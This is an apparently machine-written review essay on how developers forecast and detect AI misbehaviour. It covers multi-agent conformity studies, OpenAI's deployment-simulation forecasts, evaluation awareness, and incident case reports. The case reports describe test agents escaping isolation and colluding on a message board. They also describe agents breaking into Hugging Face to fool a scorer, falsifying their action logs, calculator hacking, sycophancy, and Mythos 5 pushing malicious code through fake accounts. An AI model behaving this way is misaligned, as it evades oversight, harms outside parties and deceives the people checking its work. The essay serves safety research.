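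*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this last effect. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete using shared resources, and each agent's prompt included a number. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different one. Each condition had 24 groups and used the same set of prompts, so the conditions differed only in which agents were grouped together.

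With a model called Sol, agents requested resource A 160 times out of 216 when the members of a group shared a number, and 158 times when their numbers differed. A tester looking at individual agents would have seen almost no difference. But no group completed all eight jobs with a shared number, while nine groups did with different numbers. Agents given the same information tend to make the same choice, and giving each a different number helped them choose different resources. This did not work for every model, since one called Haiku always chose A.

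Reid and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the whole system, in the configuration they will deploy, over many rounds of interaction. They recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment, then gradually adding agents and giving them more freedom. This is difficult because it may not be clear where the system ends, agents and connections change after release, and agents adapt to one another. The number of possible situations also multiplies with each added agent: if each can be in ten states, two agents have 100 combinations and ten have 10 billion. Testers also have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different results.

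Testing even small groups of agents takes a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once, with one Opus 5 agent per user, processes about 3.4 billion tokens. A developer could run some tests like this before a release, but not enough to find a rare group failure by sampling.

The percentages from the experiments so far are also poor estimates of everyday failure rates. Vaid gave every agent in the main experiments an impossible test, and Srinivasan and colleagues gave every team incompatible goals. Both conditions occur in real work, but not in every task.

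Most groups were copies of one model, which may exaggerate how alike agents are. But mixing models does not guarantee safety. Reid and colleagues describe four agents, built on models from more than one company, organising an event in 2025. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

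Most runs were also short, which could bias the results in either direction. Errors may need time to build up, but they may also fade when new agents take over. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

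### Forecasting a group from one agent

Some group effects are regular enough to calculate. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, returned to the naming game, this time with two words. Each remembered turn has four possible results, because the agent and its partner each chose one of the two words. An agent that remembers up to five turns can therefore have

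1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory. They could then simulate groups of any size from this table without running the model again, and the simulations closely matched games between real agents.

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% at the smallest of four sizes to 100% at the largest. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

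Trials below that size could mislead. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a trial with five agents would have suggested the wrong word for larger groups. The table of 1,365 responses gives the right answer for both sizes, as long as the agents follow the rules of the game.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, needed only two numbers per model and question. They studied nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as cats or dogs and pro- or anti-immigration, mostly in groups of 50. In each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose its own. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed

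*P* = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, *β* is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* is the agent's own bias. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours.

The equation predicts when a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would not otherwise favour. This happens if *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

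√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If *β* is 2, for example, the limit is about 0.27. Suppose 90% of a group holds the disfavoured opinion. With *h* at 0.2, an agent choosing again picks the favoured opinion only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% of agents who already hold it, so the minority shrinks and the group stays stuck. With *h* at 0.4, the agent picks the favoured opinion 17% of the time. The minority grows, which makes it easier for the next agent to switch, and eventually most of the group does.

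De Marzo and colleagues tested this on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups kept that opinion from those on which they switched to the favoured one. It also predicted fairly well how many stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, were needed to change a group's opinion. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 permanently reversed its opinion on a question about gender. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only until the researchers removed them.

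A company could show one agent majorities of different sizes to find questions on which a group of its agents is easy to manipulate. In this study, "misaligned" only means contrary to the group's usual leaning, which is harmless if the question is whether to prefer cats or dogs. The agents saw only a list of opinions and had no memory, tools or chance to argue. A forecast for agents that write code or spend money would need measurements from that kind of work, and two numbers may not be enough to describe it.

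## Pre-release predictions checked against real use

A company can check its forecasting by predicting how often a new model will misbehave, releasing the model, and then counting how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did nearly this for models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had each new model continue real ChatGPT conversations, and used its share of bad replies as a forecast of the share after release. Most forecasts came within a factor of five of the real rate, but one was too low by a factor of 21.

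### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI already tests new models on Challenging Prompts, real requests that made earlier models misbehave. These tests measure how a model handles difficult requests, but not how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the challenging prompts about hate, but only 0.038% of its replies in real use contained hateful content.

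Williams and colleagues start from ordinary conversations instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
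4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its failure rate.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose someone has spent six messages planning a wedding budget with GPT-5.2 and then asks for the total. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to that request and writes the answer. Nobody has to guess beforehand that wedding budgets might cause trouble. The simulation stops after one reply, although a real user would react to it and might take the conversation in a different direction. In early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

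The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI grader checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The results describe ordinary consumer chat, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, chats with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

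For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the real figures. The main forecasts were therefore made without seeing the results, but not strictly before release.

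### Large changes and small ones

A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which behaviours will become more or less common. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the direction of change for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model.

| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
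| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Both methods did little better than chance on small changes, which matter less. On large changes the simulation did much better, with one miss to the Challenging Prompts' six. Three of those six involved extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation's miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became 1.7 times as common when the forecast was that it would become rarer.

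The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly good. Real rates typically differed from the forecasts by a factor of about 1.75. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less informative than the average error because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also have got a high correlation.

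These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
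| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been useful to anyone deciding on the release. It predicted that the behaviour would triple, and the predicted rate was almost exactly right.

### A forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that every behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate.

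They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate *p* and a real rate *r*, the average penalty per reply is

−[*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)]

and a lower penalty is better. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. This average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Made-up facts alone cost the simulation more than its whole deficit, so without them it would have come out ahead. Without its success on lying about tools, it would have lost by much more.

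The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which does the most harm when the real rate stays about the same.

A developer cannot fully use this pattern, because nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot. But a forecast of no change can never warn of anything. A reasonable compromise might be to start from the previous model's rate and investigate whenever the simulation gives a very different one. The developer would then have investigated both lying about tools and calculator hacking, though calculator hacking for the wrong reason, because it had almost disappeared in the simulation.

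The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first seemed. The researchers had made a mistake in turning the prompt scores into forecasts. After they corrected it, the simulation predicted better for six of the nine kinds of content, down from eight. They no longer treat the comparison as confirmed, because they found and corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

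### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period they studied.

When the researchers ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have found the behaviour before users encountered it. This is encouraging because the audit did not require anyone to think of the behaviour first. However, it is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew it was there.

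GPT-5.4 was forecast to pretend to search the web while adding up numbers in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. In a billion replies, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. Most people would not be hurt by this behaviour. If it had been dangerous medical advice, though, a company might have approved the release based on the forecast, then withdrawn the model after seeing the real rate.

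### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live service, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had real conversations of its own and replayed those too. This gave them three rates for each behaviour:

- *F*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replying to GPT-5.2's old conversations;
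- *S*, from GPT-5.4 replying again, in the simulation, to its own conversations;
- *R*, the real rate.

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

*F* and *S* come from the same model in the same simulation, so *F*/*S* measures the effect of different conversations. *S* and *R* come from the same model with the same users, so *S*/*R* measures how faithful the simulation is.

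A forecast can look accurate because two errors offset each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real rate is 30, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 6, and the forecast was 3. The simulation made the rate five times too low and the older conversations halved it again, so the forecast was ten times too low. If the forecast had been 12, the older conversations would have doubled the rate, partly cancelling the simulation's error, and the forecast would have been only 2.5 times too low.

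An inaccurate simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be more accurate, but they would need another release to confirm it.

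Changes in what users ask still matter. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions at the time, so users may not have caused all of that variation. The weekly variation suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations, rather than several months' worth as Williams and colleagues did.

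They also tried 100,000 much older conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were also less reliable, and were correct 63.9% of the time. Since anyone can download WildChat, outside researchers could use it to make rough forecasts without OpenAI's private data. But these researchers usually wouldn't have the model's private reasoning, which the grader reads to judge whether the model is being deceptive. The average error for misaligned behaviours was a factor of 3.1 without this reasoning and 2.5 with it, though the difference could be due to chance.

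### Rare failures, new uses and missing categories

Researchers can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations they replay. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Developers could replay a larger share of risky conversations and correct their estimates for the oversampling, or use extreme-value forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

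The audit for new behaviours can miss rare ones. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour just below that rate could turn up more than 28,000 times in a billion replies. The conclusion also depends on the audit detecting any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence that it can do so is that it found calculator hacking.

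Even large searches can miss cases. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

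Comparing forecasts with real rates does not reveal mistakes in the grading, because Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate. The list of behaviours can also have gaps. Sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them, has no category of its own among the 20, although it led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.

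New abilities are harder to allow for, because a better model attracts requests that people didn't make of the old one. If GPT-5.2 was poor at planning a chemistry experiment, few people will have kept asking it to, and a replay of old conversations will contain few such requests even if GPT-5.4 is good at it. New products built on the model also bring requests that are missing from old conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results, which come from fairly similar models, are no evidence that the method would work for a sudden jump in what a model can do. This limitation is serious because developers would most want a forecast when such a jump occurs.

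Agents are harder to test before release. An agent might edit files, search a company's records and send messages, and its next step depends on the results. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

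To check the realism, they showed another model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the stand-in had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. They also found similar rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real sessions with the same model. They had not yet compared their forecasts for a newer model, GPT-5.5, with what it did in real use.

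### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Williams and colleagues measured three signs that GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. They also looked for what they call metagaming, or reasoning about how somebody will monitor or grade the work.

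| Source of the conversation | Labelled a test when asked | States that it is a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model identified nearly every standard test when asked, including private ones it was unlikely to have seen. It seems to have relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file called solution.py. It wrongly labelled 5% of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

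A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 could identify every SWE-Bench task as a test, yet its reasoning on those tasks never mentioned being in an alignment test. The 26.8% figure for scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge, comes almost entirely from one of the fifteen tests in that group. That test invites the model to sabotage a safety evaluation. It supplied more than half of the group's examples, and the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 44% of them. Eight of the other tests produced no such mentions.

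Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem because they look like real ones. But these figures come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might detect that.

It is harder to find out whether awareness changes what a model does. Williams and colleagues had an AI monitor read the model's reasoning and actions and rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced its decisions. The average was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real use. These averages include conversations with no metagaming, so they partly reflect how much more often it occurs in tests. The monitor also could not see what the model would have done if it had believed the test was real work.

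According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

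Both organisations found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but some or all of it may not if it came from awareness. More runs of the same test would not settle the question, because the models would behave well in it under either explanation. Researchers would need to change how realistic the test seems while keeping the task the same, or compare the models' conduct in real use.

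Awareness of being tested could also make a model's test results look too bad. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes the computers around it are simulated may attack them more freely than it would attack a real company. The break-ins show that a model can do real damage when it is wrong about whether it is in a test, but they don't show how much difference that belief made.

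### What METR thought Anthropic could rule out

Deployment simulation works for misbehaviour that is common enough to count. A company also has to judge the risk that a model might help cause a catastrophe by working against human control, and nobody can estimate that risk by counting past cases.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, rates the risk from misalignment of its own models in high-stakes settings as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report on ai.rud.is.

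Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew of would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment. It based the last claim partly on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, and tests of the current models. It also listed ways the argument could fail. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, or their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as the models grew.

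Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, published in October, was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

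That last doubt limits how much anyone can learn from a low rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment gives a low rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still put that chance at about 16% after reading a low rating. If the assessment rated a high risk as low only 5% of the time, they should put it at about 1%.

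Anthropic can justify using a model whose inclinations nobody fully understands if the model isn't capable of doing much damage. But it would also have to make that case again for each more capable model, and at some point the case would no longer be true. The company would then need good evidence about how the model is inclined to behave, which is the evidence Jurkovic and colleagues found weakest.

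Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been too confident in it.

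METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research dangerously. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but concluded that the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This was hard to judge partly because, as ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic's best tests of this kind had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

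The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks such disagreements will be hard to settle with current methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. OpenAI's forecasts are easier to judge because they include a number for each behaviour, and anyone with access to the real conversations can count how often it occurred.

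## Case reports of behaviour that developers did not expect

A case report describes a single episode in which an AI system did something its developer had not expected. It can reveal behaviour that no test measured, and sometimes who had noticed something odd beforehand. In most of the recent cases, people already knew about the general kind of behaviour, but the developer was not checking for it at the time.

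### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

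The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, which covered maths, coding, general chat and personality. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against the good results and chose to release the update.

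By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and early usage that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

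OpenAI suspects that the same problem affected the training. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, which may have weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

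Large-scale use multiplied the harm in this case but did not cause the behaviour. The flattery was common enough that a small test asking for opinions on bad ideas would probably have found it.

### Harm that builds up over long use

Some harms develop over a long conversation, or over months of conversations, so tests of single replies can miss them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. That month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to the death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

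The best figures on how many people are at risk also come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively.

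These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who used a chatbot less or not at all.

In March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 people. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. However, participants largely chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use instead. OpenAI had this evidence of a possible problem a month before it released the flattering update. It later wrote that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release process.

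### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It turned off some of the safeguards that protect its public products and started tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, and about 700 of these took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some internal data and four private collections of code.

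Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

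Many of the agents could not solve their tasks in the way the instructions required. They soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out more about the scorer so that they could fool it. The scorer checked only the answers, so they gained nothing from the intrusion.

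Before the investigation began, Cotra was very wrong about what had happened, despite having studied the risks of advanced AI for years. Cotra assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that they had all come from one original agent, and that they had perhaps seen one another's notes by accident. Cotra also expected the motive to be stealing answers. In fact, agents that OpenAI had started separately sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

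Another surprise was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and long-running agents recruited others to do so. The last was that agents tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, fairly obvious fakes. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but a human investigator would be reading the same records.

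### Warnings before the intrusion

Similar behaviour had first appeared two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and over time the notes became a shared message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several later occasions when staff saw part of the problem.

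| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service, after heavy agent activity had crashed it | Staff repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
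| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion the next day |

The repairs in early July also wiped the message board, but agents had built a new one by the evening of 8 July. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for the public, says that early signs "should have" led to a faster response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

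After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and also found signs that nobody had counted. Unauthorised communication and attempts to get around restrictions had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

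### How rare the conditions were

In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals.

These conditions do not look especially rare. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The same combination had occurred in May, when agents kept trying tasks that needed files they could not reach and left notes for one another.

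A condition that is rare for one agent can also be likely to occur in a large group. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is about 86%. The other agents then only have to find the board. Once the intrusion began, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, much as cheating spread among the agents in Vaid's laboratory networks. Agent scale therefore mattered most in this case, though the agents also needed enough skill and time to use what they learned from one another.

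Agents also worked together in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident described earlier, which happened later that month and mostly involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same hacking challenge. Later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had made the agents believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This suggests that other testers can easily recreate OpenAI's combination of conditions. However, AISI's agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour.

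OpenAI has better evidence that its public products are less prone to this. When it repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. But with a hundred times as many runs, the number of attacks would return to about its earlier level.

### Imagined but not looked for

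Several people who write about AI risk thought the incident confirmed old warnings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the incident matched earlier predictions in more ways at once than even thezvi had thought possible.

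The general pattern was foreseeable. Researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade, and OpenAI tried to seal off its tests because it knew that agents might look for answers online. But a warning that AI agents may cheat and escape gives no probability for a particular test, and it would have applied equally to a much smaller incident. OpenAI could not have used it to predict that 700 agents would be involved rather than one.

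OpenAI had imagined that models might cheat in this way, but it did not run its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour.

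The organised cooperation is more likely to be something nobody had imagined in detail. OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, but apparently did not expect agents with different tasks to form a team of hundreds, with coordinators and recruiters, even though this somewhat lowered their own scores. A monitor that looked only for agents cheating on their own tasks might miss an agent that was helping another agent cheat. To catch that, a company would need people who investigate odd behaviour before they know whether it is dangerous, which OpenAI's staff had a chance to do in May.

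AISI had given earlier models internet access in tests because it considered the risk acceptable, and it admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the industry had been doing what OpenAI did "for years", and that the models' abilities had changed. Years of safe tests with weaker models were therefore poor evidence about the new ones.

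### Searching old logs

OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past tests, and the next day it found the first three of the four break-ins described earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of those three to April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth break-in dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

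Anthropic might not have found these cases for a long time if OpenAI had kept quiet. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The delay also means that when a company says it knows of no incidents, this is weak evidence that none occurred unless the company has searched for them.

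OpenAI's search was larger. Two of its staff told a security conference that they had reviewed more than 7 billion records of agents' work, according to notes by Arent, who attended. In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had found nothing else as severe, but had found a few other cases in which models used login details already exposed online.

Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after a testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, three days after the behaviour began. It then started checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour.

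### Why incidents are hard to count

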